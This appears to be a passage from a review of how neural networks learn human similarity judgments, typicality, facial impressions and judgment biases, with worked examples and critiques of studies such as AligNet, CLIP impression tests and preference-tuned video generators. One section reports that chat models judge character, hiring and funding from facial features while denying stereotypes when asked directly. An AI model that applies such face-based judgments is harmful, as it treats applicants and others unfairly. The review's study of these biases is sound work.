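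The scores fell into four groups, from almost undistorted images to images that people identified no better than chance. The researchers excluded the hardest group from the network comparison because nobody can make characteristic errors on an unrecognizable image. They then compared 31 networks with people on moderately and severely distorted images, combining error consistency with misclassification agreement and dividing by the agreement between people.

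On moderately distorted images, vision-language models and convolutional networks made more human-like errors than vision transformers, even though the transformers were typically more accurate on nearly undistorted images. On severely distorted images, vision-language models and vision transformers made more human-like errors than convolutional networks, whose errors had little in common with people's. All the networks agreed with people much less than people agreed with each other.

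Moderate distortions sometimes created what Xu and colleagues call false leads, images that several people misidentified in the same way. Some of these images also misled networks. When contrast was severely reduced, people largely failed on the same images but gave different wrong answers.

Xu and colleagues suggest that vision-language models may make human-like errors because they learn from captions, but these models also differ from the other networks in size and training data. None of the networks had learned from label distributions, so the ranking doesn't show what such training would add, only that a test of its effect needs more than one level of difficulty.

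Xu and colleagues consider human-like errors more acceptable because people can anticipate them, but such errors are also harder for people to catch. Suppose a network and a human reviewer are each right on 80% of images. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on 4% of images. If κ is 0.5, both are wrong on 12%, so the reviewer has three times as many chances to approve a mistake.

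## Typicality, prototypes and thematic association in concept spaces

Nearly everyone labels a clear photograph of a penguin as a bird, so its label proportions are much like a robin's. Similarity judgments can reveal a difference that labels don't, because a penguin may look more like a seal than a robin. People also pair things that are not alike, such as a dog and a bone. A network trained on such judgments can learn these patterns, which cause errors when someone uses its representations to sort things by kind.

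### Graded categories

People consider some members of a category better examples than others, a difference called typicality. A robin seems a better example of a bird than a penguin does, although biologically both are equally birds. Rosch and Mervis (1975) found that the most typical members of a category share the most attributes with other members and the fewest with members of other categories. Robins fly and perch, as most birds do, while penguins swim and cannot fly.

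Category boundaries are also unstable. In *Natural categories*, participants agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not. They disagreed about items of middling typicality, such as bookends, and often changed their answers about these items between sessions.

Typicality can also arise in a network without human ratings. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) analyzes networks that learn which properties each item has. It uses singular value decomposition to break the table of items and properties into patterns, and defines an item's typicality as its weight in the pattern for a category. If a robin and a sparrow both have feathers and fly, while a penguin only has feathers, the strongest pattern gives the robin and the sparrow a weight of 0.66 each and the penguin 0.37. After training, the network places the items along its "bird" axis in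 proportion to these weights. A network that represents penguins as less typical birds therefore did not necessarily learn to do so from people.

### Asymmetry and context

Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, argued that distance is a poor model of similarity. The distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A, but people judge North Korea to be more similar to China than China is to North Korea. Tversky instead treats each thing as a set of features and defines the similarity of a to b as

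S(a, b) = θ·f(A ∩ B) − α·f(A − B) − β·f(B − A)

Here A and B are the two feature sets, f measures how prominent a group of features is, and θ, α and β are weights. Swapping a and b changes the result:

S(a, b) − S(b, a) = (α − β)·[f(B − A) − f(A − B)]

If people attend more to the thing they are comparing than to the thing they compare it with, α is larger than β, and the less prominent thing is more similar to the more prominent one than the more prominent one is to it. For example, suppose the features North Korea and China share count for 5, those only North Korea has count for 1, and those only China has count for 4, with θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2. North Korea's similarity to China is then 5 − 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 3.4, while China's similarity to North Korea is 5 − 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.6.

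A fixed vector space cannot reproduce asymmetric similarity judgments, because a dot product, a cosine and a distance all give the same number in both directions. *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (2017) notes that the cosine also obeys a version of the triangle inequality, which limits how different two things can be if both resemble a third. Tversky's example is that Jamaica resembles Cuba in location and Cuba resembled Russia in politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not alike. If each similar pair has a cosine of 0.9, the angle between its vectors is about 26°, so the angle between Jamaica and Russia is at most about 52° and their cosine is at least 0.62. AligNet's dot products are not bound by this limit, since a longer vector for Cuba can raise its similarity to both countries, but they are still symmetric.

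A symmetric space can still produce asymmetric choices. Suppose the similarity is 2 for penguin and robin, 1 for penguin and sparrow, and 4 for robin and sparrow. If a network converts these numbers into probabilities to choose a match for the penguin, it picks the robin 73% of the time. For the robin, it picks the penguin only 12% of the time, because the sparrow is a much better match. *Tversky Neural Networks* (2025) goes further and builds a trainable version of Tversky's formula into the network. Such a network would learn little about asymmetry from the odd-one-out task, though, because people choose among unordered pairs.

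Context creates a separate problem, since fixed vectors allow only one similarity per pair. Born and colleagues solve this by turning a context image c into a matrix A_c, which changes how much each direction in the space counts:

s(i, j | c) = xᵢᵀ A_c xⱼ

The vectors xᵢ and xⱼ have length 1. A picture of a deer can change the odd one out from the dog to the canoe. Suppose one axis stands for animals and the other for vehicles, with the dog at (1, 0), the canoe at (0, 1) and the horse-drawn cart at (0.6, 0.8). Without context, the cart's similarity is 0.6 to the dog and 0.8 to the canoe, so the dog is the odd one out. If the deer doubles the weight of the animal axis and halves that of the vehicle axis, the similarities become 1.2 and 0.4, and the canoe is the odd one out.

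Some of the reported gain of up to 15% probably comes from simply giving the model the center image, on which people based their choices. Participants in the original experiment saw nine images and picked the two that most resembled the one in the center. Born and colleagues then treated the center image as context and an unpicked image as the odd one out. People may therefore have picked the dog and the cart because each resembled the deer, not because they resembled each other. The method also doesn't solve the problem of asymmetry, because A_c is symmetric.

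### When an average stands for a category

A simple way to classify with a concept space is to average the vectors of each category's labeled examples, use that average as the category's prototype, and assign each new item to the category with the nearest prototype. Suppose that one coordinate measures how well an animal's body suits swimming and the other how well it suits flying, and that the averages are (1, 9) for birds, (9, 0) for fish and (1, 0) for mammals.

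| Animal | Coordinates | Distance to bird average | Distance to fish average | Distance to mammal average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | (1, 8) | 1.0 | 11.3 | 8.0 |
| Penguin | (7, 1) | 10.0 | 2.2 | 6.1 |
| Whale | (8, 0) | 11.4 | 1.0 | 7.0 |

The rule classifies the robin correctly but labels both the penguin and the whale as fish, because the penguin is an atypical bird and the whale, a mammal, looks like a typical fish.

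More information can correct the penguin's classification. For example, a third coordinate could represent feathers, with a value of 10 for penguins and the bird average and 0 for the fish average. The penguin is still 10.0 from the bird average but now 10.2 from the fish average, so the rule narrowly classifies it as a bird. If alignment training then shrinks the feather axis by 10%, because people's choices seldom depend on feathers, the distance to the fish average drops to 9.3 and the rule classifies the penguin as a fish again.

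A classifier trained on many labeled penguins could compensate for their misplacement by giving feathers more weight. With a single photograph per category, it has little basis for doing so and depends mainly on the distances it starts with. Alignment training often helps when examples are this scarce, but misplacing a whale or penguin also does the most damage then.

### Things that go together

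*Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models* (2026) distinguishes taxonomic similarity, based on shared features, from thematic relatedness, in which things play different roles in the same scene, like coffee and a mug. Across ten experiments, *Thematic relations in adults' concepts* (2001) found that salient thematic relations affect how adults sort things, what they infer about them and how they verify category membership, although psychologists had often found that children group things by theme and adults by kind. Pairing a dog with a bone is reasonable when stocking a pet shop, but it becomes an error when it leads a network to extend a label such as "animal" from the dog to the bone.

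A few such pairings can affect many other items, because a linear map like AligNet's changes the whole space at once. Let the first coordinate stand for animals and the second for small objects, with a dog at (2, 0), a rabbit at (1, 0) and a bone at (0, 2). Suppose the map can link the two axes with a strength m, so that the similarity of (a, b) and (c, d) becomes

ac + bd + m(ad + bc)

Training on thematic choices raises m. The table also includes a horse at (3, 0) and a spoon at (0, 1), which nobody judged.

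| | m = 0 | m = 0.3 | m = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of dog and rabbit | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Similarity of dog and bone | 0 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Similarity of horse and spoon | 0 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Probability that dog and bone are the closest pair among dog, rabbit and bone | 11% | 26% | 51% |

If about a quarter of people pair the dog with the bone, a map that matches their answers already makes the two moderately similar. If half do, the map places the dog closer to the bone than to the rabbit. In both cases, it also moves the horse closer to the spoon. With 1,152 dimensions, AligNet's teacher may be able to bring dogs and bones together without affecting horses and spoons, but only if its vectors encode what is special about the dog and the bone as a pair.

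How much thematic association affects AligNet depends on how often people chose by theme. Any given pair of objects appears in only about eight of the 4.7 million THINGS choices on average, so one thematic pair has little influence. Many pairs that share a direction in the concept space, such as animals and their food, could together have more influence.

*Prosodic Structure as a Critical Component in Phonemic Language Modelling* (2026) describes a test that would detect the problem. The test compares a word's similarity to another word of the same kind with its similarity to a thematic partner, and reports how often the same-kind word wins and by how much. In the example, rabbit's margin over bone as a match for dog falls from 2.0 to 0.8 and then to −0.4. The paper notes that models which learn from the contexts in which words appear often fail to separate the two relations. *Disentangling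 Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models* points out that the standard benchmarks WordSim-353 and MEN mix these relations. They would therefore miss this failure, while SimLex-999 isolates similarity of kind.

### Reasoning from typical cases

Typicality also affects what people infer. People are more willing to conclude that all birds have an unfamiliar property when told that robins have it than when told that penguins do. This is often sensible, because robins share more properties with other birds than penguins do. But it can lead to a logical error called the inclusion fallacy, in which people find the inference from robins to all birds more convincing than the inference from robins to ostriches. Since ostriches are birds, the conclusion about all birds cannot be more probable than the conclusion about ostriches.

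The conjunction fallacy has a similar structure. In Tversky and Kahneman's example, many people who read about Linda, an outspoken woman concerned with social justice, judge it more probable that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Judging by resemblance produces this answer. Suppose that, on a scale of political activism from 0 to 10, Linda is at 9, the average bank teller at 2 and the average feminist bank teller at 7. Linda is then 7 points from the average bank teller and 2 from the average feminist bank teller. A network that treats the two descriptions as competing categories, scores each as e^(−distance) and converts the scores into probabilities gives "feminist bank teller" more than 99%. More accurate coordinates wouldn't help, because distance to an average doesn't reflect that one category contains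 the other.

*Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (2021) tested whether language models favor typical members in statements about category membership, and whether they more readily extend a made-up ability to all birds when told that a typical bird has it ("robins can dax"). The models of that time showed both effects, but modestly. *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models* (2023) found that the probabilities models assigned to category members correlated with human typicality rankings in nearly all categories.

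Models' certainty followed a less consistent pattern. Models that fill in missing words were more certain about typical items, as people are, while models that predict the next word were less certain about them. A network can therefore favor the same category members as people do without matching their pattern of certainty. These models learned from text, where people mention typical and atypical members differently, so the results don't isolate the effect of training on similarity judgments.

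### What alignment training does to categories

AligNet corrected the lizard example as part of a wider reorganization. Muttenthaler and colleagues measured how distances between pairs of ImageNet images changed at different levels of the category hierarchy. The table gives the average change for one standard classifier, in standard deviations of all the changes in that network. Negative numbers mean that the images moved closer together relative to other pairs.

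| Relation between the images | Human-aligned teacher | Control teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Same narrow category (two Dalmatians) | −1.73 | +1.78 |
| Same everyday category (two dogs of different breeds) | −1.51 | +1.45 |
| Same broad category (a dog and a lizard) | −0.75 | −0.83 |
| Different broad categories (a dog and a chair) | +0.40 | −0.10 |

The human judgments made a large difference within narrow categories. Without them, photographs of the same kind of thing moved apart, perhaps because the network relied more on color and style. But the control teacher also drew members of broad categories together relative to unrelated things, so part of the correction that moved lizards toward other animals may not have required human similarity judgments. Each column has its own scale, so the sizes of these changes are not strictly comparable.

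These averages also can't show whether whales moved closer to sharks or to cows. All three are animals, so the broad-category result would look good either way. Alignment training corrects the lizard's placement because people and biologists agree that lizards are not plants. The risk is in narrower categories where people's sense of similarity differs from biological classification.

When Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted only a linear map to the human choices, the smallest classifier's agreement with people fell from 92.2% to 85.3% on triplets with two images from one category and one from another. A larger classifier improved from 88.7% to 93.3%, so the loss isn't inevitable, and full AligNet training raised the small one to 93.8%. Fitting broad human similarity can therefore blur category boundaries, but the comparison doesn't distinguish typical from atypical members or identify thematic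 pairings. Testing for typicality or thematic errors would require triplets chosen for the purpose, such as a penguin with a robin and a seal, or a dog with a rabbit and a bone.

Language models show a similar tightening of categories after a different kind of training. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) tested 77 models on which of two things was more similar to a third. Models fine-tuned to follow instructions agreed more closely with people and placed members of the same category closer together. Tighter clusters reduce errors only if each item is in the right cluster. For example, a whale placed within a tight cluster of fish is harder to classify correctly than one that lies between fish and mammals.

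### Human-like similarity from eight classes

Mehta and Bonner achieved their high agreement with THINGS choices without training on any similarity judgments. They passed ImageNet photographs through an existing network, found the directions along which its vectors varied most, and split the images at the median of each direction. Three splits produce eight classes, so a label carries at most three bits of information. They then trained new networks from scratch to predict these labels.

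The result held for several architectures and all ten groups of objects tested. Even with about 1% of the images, networks trained on the coarse labels agreed with people more closely than a network trained on all the images with the usual thousand classes. But the choice of classes mattered, since networks trained on classes based on raw pixel values matched brain recordings less well than an untrained network did.

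Human influence still entered the training through the labels. Some came from CLIP, which learned from captions, and others from AlexNet, which learned from object names supplied by people. In another version, the researchers defined the classes by hand. Captions alone can convey much about how people judge similarity. In *Words Are All You Need?*, Marjieh, van Rijn and colleagues (2022) compared 611 image, sound and video networks with predictions based on people's short descriptions of single items. The descriptions predicted similarity judgments better than the networks did, and combining the two worked best. Mehta and Bonner's result therefore shows that a network can do without human similarity judgments, but leaves open whether it needs human categories.

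A network can agree closely with human similarity judgments, and also place whales among fish, without having been trained on any such judgments. This weakens any claim that a network inherited this error from people if the claim rests on the network's overall resemblance to them. In the version with handmade classes, whales, sharks and cows would all count as large, natural, outdoor things. These labels don't distinguish the three animals, so appearance may determine which animals the network places near whales.

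A test for inheritance should therefore include a copy of the network trained on coarse labels, alongside copies trained with the human-aligned teacher and the control teacher. Suppose the original network groups whales with fish on 10% of suitable triplets, the copy trained on coarse labels on 30%, and the copy trained with the human-aligned teacher on 34%. If these two copies agree equally well with people overall, learning broad categories could explain most of the increase, and only about 4 percentage points would suggest an effect of the similarity judgments.

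Thematic errors, such as placing a dog closer to a bone than to a rabbit, might provide clearer evidence. Broad classes such as "small" and "natural" give a network little reason to make these errors, while human choices sometimes do. If the errors increased only after training on human choices, coarse categories could not easily explain the increase, as long as the test photographs don't show the two things against similar backgrounds.

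## Social stereotypes learned from impression and similarity judgments

Nobody can tell from a photograph whether a stranger is honest, but people form an opinion within moments and agree with each other a fair amount. Some researchers deliberately train networks on these opinions. Other networks learn them, without anyone intending it, from captions or preference ratings, and perhaps from similarity judgments.

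### A million first impressions

Peterson, Uddenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Deep models of superficial face judgments*, set out to model impression judgments, in which people rate a person's character or ability from appearance alone. More than 4,000 people rated faces on 34 attributes, some visible, such as age and hair color, and others hidden, such as trustworthiness and belief in God. The dataset, One Million Impressions, contains 1,020,000 ratings of about 1,000 faces, with at least 30 people rating each face on each attribute. StyleGAN2, a network trained on 70,000 photographs of faces, generated the faces they rated.

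The generator draws each face from a vector z of 512 numbers. For every attribute, the researchers fitted a linear formula that predicts the average rating y from this vector:

y = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w₅₁₂z₅₁₂

The weights w₁ to w₅₁₂ define a direction w in the space of faces. To make a face look more trustworthy, the researchers add a multiple βw to its vector z, and the generator draws the face from z + βw. The predicted rating rises by β‖w‖², where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights.

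Suppose predicted trustworthiness is 50 + 8 × smile − 6 × jaw width, where smile and jaw width are invented coordinates. A face at (1, 0.5) gets a prediction of 55. Since w is (8, −6), a step of βw with β = 0.1 moves the face to (1.8, −0.1). This raises the prediction by β‖w‖² = 0.1 × 100 = 10, to 65.

For most attributes, the formulas explained between half and nearly 80% of the variation in average ratings of new faces. They did much worse on "typical", "familiar" and "gay". For "familiar", the noise ceiling was also low, probably because which faces look familiar depends on whom each rater knows.

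Peterson and colleagues then ran 20 experiments with 1,000 new participants, using artificial faces and photographs of real people. Each experiment showed 50 faces at three levels of one attribute. Ratings rose steadily with the manipulation in every experiment except the one on familiarity in real photographs. The model can therefore edit a photograph of a real person to change the impression it makes.

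### Accurate about raters, not about faces

The formulas accurately predict the average rating. But nobody can check whether the ratings in One Million Impressions predict behavior, because the faces are generated and do not belong to real people. A model could fit the trustworthiness ratings perfectly and still be no better than chance at identifying honest people.

Keles, Lin and Adolphs (2021) write in *A Cautionary Note on Predicting Social Judgments from Faces with Deep Neural Networks* that social judgments of real faces are mostly either invalid or of unknown validity, and that the ratings in their own study "almost certainly lack validity".

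Real outcomes can also make an impression look more valid than it is. Competent-looking candidates tend to do better in elections, and some evidence suggests that their looks cause part of the advantage. Winning is then a poor test of whether they are competent, because voters form the same impression. An outcome that depends less on other people's opinions is a better test. A 2016 study of chief executives by Stoker, Garretsen and Spreeuwers comes closer to such a test and found, according to its title, that faces "signal selection but not performance".

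### One judgment predicts another

A model of trustworthiness ratings may have learned something other than trustworthiness. Keles and colleagues fitted models for 14 attributes to ratings of 183 White faces, then tested them on five other collections with new faces and different raters. They represented each face with features from a network trained only to recognize individuals. These features predicted social judgments in the new collections with an average correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.43 for features from an object-recognition network and 0.38 for measurements such as eye size and face width.

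The predictions transferred well but were not specific to one attribute. The femininity model also predicted how aggressive, competent and criminal the faces looked to people. In one collection, the trustworthiness model predicted judgments of femininity and criminality better than judgments of trustworthiness. These links reflected people's ratings, since attributes that went together in the ratings had similar weights in the models. The correlations between ratings did not differ significantly from those between weights.

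Peterson and colleagues offer a way to change one impression while holding another constant. If s is the direction for the first attribute and t the direction for the second, they move the face along

s − t(s · t) / ‖t‖²

If femininity has the direction (6, −8) in the invented example, the step that raised predicted trustworthiness by 10 points also raises predicted femininity by 9.6. Removing the part of the trustworthiness direction that it shares with femininity leaves (2.24, 1.68). With the same β, a step along this new direction leaves predicted femininity unchanged but raises predicted trustworthiness by only 0.8, because most of the original effect came from features that the two impressions share.

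How strongly trait ratings correlate depends on the faces. In One Million Impressions, ratings of dominance and trustworthiness correlated at −0.81, while earlier studies typically found about −0.2. The newer collection includes children's faces, but these did not explain the difference.

### Impressions that came with the captions

CLIP learns to match images with their captions, and this is enough for it to acquire some human impressions of faces, even though it was not trained on ratings of them. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, tested 43 CLIP models on the faces from One Million Impressions. For each face, they measured how much closer it lay to a phrase such as "a photo of someone who is outgoing" than to the same phrase with "shy". They then correlated these differences with the human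 ratings.

The table gives the average correlation for models trained on three amounts of data.

| Impression | 80 million images | 400 million images | 2.3 billion images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Attractive | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Gay | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Smart | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Trustworthy | −0.06 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Liberal | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Dominant | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

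Wolfe and colleagues conclude that models form human-like impressions of traits that a face cannot show, such as trustworthiness and sexuality, only when trained on the largest dataset. Their results support this for trustworthiness. But the models' impressions of sexuality and smartness already resembled people's with 80 million training images, and their impressions of political leaning became less human-like with more data.

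Agreement among raters predicted how closely CLIP matched their impressions better than the amount of data did. Across the 34 attributes, the correlation between agreement and CLIP's match was 0.72 to 0.76, while the number of parameters made no detectable difference. Wolfe and colleagues take this to mean that CLIP learns a bias more readily when a society shares it.

That is plausible, but some of the correlation would appear anyway. Noise in the average ratings lowers every correlation with them, so a true correlation of 0.6 would be measured as 0.57 at a reliability of 0.9 and as 0.42 at a reliability of 0.5. People also agree most about things they can see, such as age and a smile, and CLIP can learn these without learning a stereotype.

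Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, also found that data matter more than architecture. They ran 26 tests on 131 CLIP models to see, for instance, whether a model places one racial group closer than another to pleasant words or pictures. The choice of training data predicted the results best, and data filtered to improve accuracy tended to produce stronger human-like associations.

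More accurate models also showed some of these associations more strongly, but the clearest cases were preferences for flowers over insects and for musical instruments over weapons, which are not really prejudices. For gender, the more accurate models tended to associate men with pleasant things, whereas people more often favor women.

### Changing one feature of a face at a time

In ordinary photographs, age, gender and race are correlated with other differences. If younger people smile more in pictures, a model that responds to smiles will seem to favor the young. *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* (Hausladen, Knott and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by using 18,000 synthetic faces. Each of 100 starting faces had six versions, showing a woman and a man of each of three races, with everything else kept as similar as possible. Further versions varied age, smile,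 lighting or pose one at a time. The researchers measured how much closer each picture was to descriptions such as "a photo of a friendly person" than to "a photo of a person".

Smiling changed CLIP's associations more than age did, and lighting changed them about as much as age. Race and gender also affected them, and Black women were often at the extremes. CLIP associated frowning Black women with competence less than any other group, and broadly smiling Black women more than any other. These patterns were much less clear in two collections of ordinary photographs, where expression and lighting vary freely.

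Some of CLIP's responses, like the positive effect of a smile, match people's, but others don't. An earlier study found that people rate White women as less warm in middle age than in youth. CLIP showed such a decline for Black women but not for White women. The comparison is loose because the earlier study used fewer age groups and did not control expression or lighting. Hausladen and colleagues also tested only one version of CLIP. Still, if people don't share CLIP's bias, CLIP can't have simply copied it from them. The bias could come from how photographs and captions of Black women differ from others in the training data, which Hausladen and colleagues didn't examine.

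### Language models that judge character

*Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* (Lehr, Lothe and Banaji, 2026) reports 13 experiments, with nearly 8,000 trials, on chat models that accept images as well as text. GPT-4o's judgments of competence and trustworthiness depended on facial features much as people's do. The effect extended to related traits and even to the faces of other primates, which were not in its training data. It also appeared when the researchers asked about murder and human trafficking, and when the model chose whom to hire or which founder should receive venture capital. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the same patterns, usually more strongly.

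The primate faces make it unlikely that the model was repeating opinions about particular faces it had seen. But the experiments can't show where the tendency came from, because captions, writing about faces and later tuning on human feedback could all have contributed.

Lehr and colleagues contrast these results with the models' reluctance to endorse stereotypes about race and gender. The same contrast appears in text-only models, which can reject a stereotype when asked directly and still show it in indirect tests. The researchers infer that developers have trained models to avoid certain topics without giving them a general rule against judging people unfairly. This inference fits the results, but the experiments didn't test it by varying the models' training.

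### Training on judgments of social scenes

The closest counterpart to AligNet for social material is a set of video networks that Garcia and Isik (2025), in *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, fine-tuned on odd-one-out choices. Their 245 participants made 49,484 choices among 250 three-second clips of two people interacting. For clips i and j and an odd one out k, part of the training minimizes

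max{0, d(i, j) − d(i, k) + 0.2}

where d is the distance between two clips in the network. If i and j are 0.5 apart and i and k are 0.6 apart, the loss is 0.1. Training reduces it by bringing i and j together or moving k away, until the gap reaches 0.2. Another part of the loss matches the overall pattern of distances to the human one.

After one network was trained on human similarity choices, its distances explained 16.5% of the variation in human similarity judgments, up from 5.8%, against a noise ceiling of about 21%. A copy trained on the similarity of written captions reached only 12.3%, so the human choices contributed something that the captions lacked. Training on the human choices also made it easier to decode from the network how positive an interaction looked and how power was divided between the two people, although the training data had no labels for either.

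A model could learn a stereotype in the same way. If participants tend to assume that the man in a pair is in charge, they may group clips on that basis, and training will move those clips together. Garcia and Isik warn that such models "may also inherit human biases" but leave the analysis to future work. As a first test, researchers could film the same interactions with the actors' genders swapped and compare three networks that Garcia and Isik already have: the original, the copy trained on human choices and the copy trained on captions.

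### Video generators before and after preference tuning

Preference tuning has produced more direct evidence. People choose the better of two images, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and a generator then learns to produce what the reward model scores highly. In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) compared two published video generators with their preference-tuned versions. They requested videos of a person doing one of 42 activities, such as baking or reading, and used three vision-language models to classify the person's gender and ethnicity.

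When the prompt named an ethnicity but no gender, the share of men rose from 74% to 76% in one pair of generators and from 88% to 92% in the other. These figures measure departure from an even split across a set of videos, so a single video of a man baking is not an error. Cai and colleagues use the even split as a reference point and do not claim that it describes the world.

When the prompt named no ethnicity, the paper's score for White overrepresentation rose slightly after tuning in the first pair and fell from 0.69 to 0.64 in the second, but the fall does not reflect a smaller share of White people. The score is a group's share of the videos minus the share it would have under an equal split. The paper gives that equal share as one seventh, but some published scores are lower than −1/7, which would require a negative number of videos. The scores add up correctly only if the equal share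 depends on how many groups appeared, which in the second pair was five before tuning and four after. On that basis, the White share was 89% both times, and the score fell because Black people no longer appeared after tuning, which raised the equal share from 20% to 25%.

A further experiment tuned one generator with different reward models. The table converts its scores to shares in the same way.

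| Reward model used for tuning | Its gender preference | Men in videos | White people in videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% | 89% |
| HPSv2.0 | Men | 96% | 87% |
| HPSv2.1 | Women, slightly | 61% | 93% |
| PickScore | Women, slightly | 69% | 88% |
| Trained to prefer men | Men, strongly | 98% | Not reported |
| Trained to prefer women | Women, strongly | 65% | Not reported |

Tuning moved the gender balance toward each reward model's preference, and two of the three existing reward models reduced the original skew. The last two rows are the best evidence that the preferences caused the shift. Those reward models learned from the same images with opposite labels, so only the labels can explain the difference between 98% and 65%. But the researchers assigned the labels by rule, and real people's preferences are much less consistent.

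The link to human preferences is weaker. HPSv2.0 began as a CLIP model with almost no gender preference and developed a strong one when trained on human choices. In those choices, people more often preferred the image of a man for 18 of 26 activities. In PickScore's data, they more often preferred the image of a woman for 11 of 18 activities, a split that could easily arise by chance. The competing images also differed in more than gender, so people may simply have chosen the better picture.

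### An instrument for studying prejudice, or a judge that applies it

Peterson and colleagues intend a trustworthiness score of 65 to predict how raters would judge the face in a photograph, not how trustworthy the person is. Psychologists can use their model to create faces that differ in one impression and test how people respond. For this purpose, the model should reproduce the raters' stereotype faithfully rather than correct it.

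Wolfe and colleagues suggest that CLIP could serve as a cheaper tool of this kind, since it acquires impressions without researchers having to collect ratings. It would be a crude tool, because even the models trained on the most data match human ratings of trustworthiness at only 0.36 and of dominance at 0.11. Researchers who used them in place of participants would often get the wrong answer. Hausladen and colleagues propose a safer use, which is to generate hypotheses with the model and then test them on people.

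An employer who uses the same output to rank applicants treats it as a judgment of character. Peterson and colleagues warn that their data and models could perpetuate the biases they measure. The hiring decisions in Lehr and colleagues' experiments show that general-purpose models can apply such biases without special training.

A model can also apply a bias more uniformly than people do. Suppose an applicant's face leads 60% of interviewers to reject them. If the applicant applies to five companies, each with its own independent interviewer, there is a 92% chance that at least one won't reject them. If all five companies use a model that always outputs the majority judgment, all five will reject the applicant.

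## Judgment biases in language models: pretraining, tuning and amplification

A language model learns from people in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection, most of it human writing. Developers then tune this base model on examples of good answers (instruction tuning), and often on people's choices between pairs of answers. Either stage could pass on human biases, and a model might also develop a bias that is found in neither the texts nor the people who compared the answers.

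### Three routes to a biased answer

To show that a model imitated a bias in text, researchers can train copies of it on texts that differ in that bias. *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023) comes close to this design. It fine-tuned models on Twitter posts by US partisans and found that the models took on the biases in those posts.

To isolate the effect of tuning, researchers have to compare a base model with its tuned version, and preferably with a copy tuned on other data. Showing that a bias emerged independently is hardest. The bias has to concern something the training material can't have covered, such as an invented social group, and the test has to rule out any real difference that would justify the bias.

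Text can also pass on a bias just by describing it. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) gave GPT-4o and Qwen reports of human behavior that clearly revealed nothing about people's preferences. The models followed the reported behavior anyway. Yechiam and Tarabeih warn that papers about biases could become self-fulfilling for language models. But these reports were in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that models acquire biases from such papers during pretraining.

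### Base models and their tuned versions

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, compared base and tuned models on three biases. One is the certainty effect. Many people prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, but also prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000. Each choice is reasonable alone, but together they are inconsistent. If u is the value of a prize and winning nothing is worth 0, taking the certain $3,000 implies

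u(3,000) > 0.8·u(4,000)

Dividing both sides by four gives 0.25·u(3,000) > 0.2·u(4,000), which contradicts the first choice.

Belief bias is the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. "All diamonds are gems, some gems are transparent, so some diamonds are transparent" is invalid, but the error is easier to see when made-up words replace "diamonds" and "gems". In the decoy effect, people choosing between two phones become more likely to pick one of them when a third phone is added that is clearly worse than that one.

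The bias score is the share of answers in which the model picks a target option when the biasing element is present, minus the share when it is absent. If a model picks the target 90% of the time with a decoy and 70% without, it scores 0.20. For belief bias, the target is the correct answer, so the score is how much more often the model is right when believability favors the correct answer than when the argument uses made-up words.

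| Model | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments | Decoy effect, cheaper target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, base | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | −0.17 |
| GPT-3.5, instruction tuning | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 | −0.08 |
| GPT-3.5, also human feedback | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.08 |
| T5, base | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 | −0.15 |
| Flan-T5, instruction tuning | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
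| Mistral, base | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Mistral, instruction tuning | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 | −0.03 |

Most bias scores rose with tuning, but a base model can score low without judging well, since a model that answers at random scores 0. In the decoy test, the base GPT-3 almost always chose whichever option came last. In the GPT models, accuracy on the logic problems rose together with belief bias, so a model may need some ability before it can show the bias.

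For one of the biases, tuning may have revealed a tendency that the base Mistral model already had. When the prompt included a few unrelated questions and answers to show the format, the base model's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the tuned version's 0.29. The other base models' scores stayed low even with examples, so this can't be the whole explanation.

### Swapping the tuning data

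If tuning data determined a model's biases, two base models tuned on the same data should have similar biases. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky tested this in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) by tuning OLMo-7B and T5-11B on each other's instruction data as well as their own. They repeated each combination with three random seeds and measured 32 biases in every resulting model. They then tested whether the models' bias scores grouped better by base model or by tuning data.

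One measure of grouping is the silhouette score. For each model it equals

(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to models in the same group and b the average distance to models in the other group. The average score was 0.104 for grouping by base model, 0.028 for grouping by tuning data and 0.014 for random groups. Only the first differed significantly from chance.

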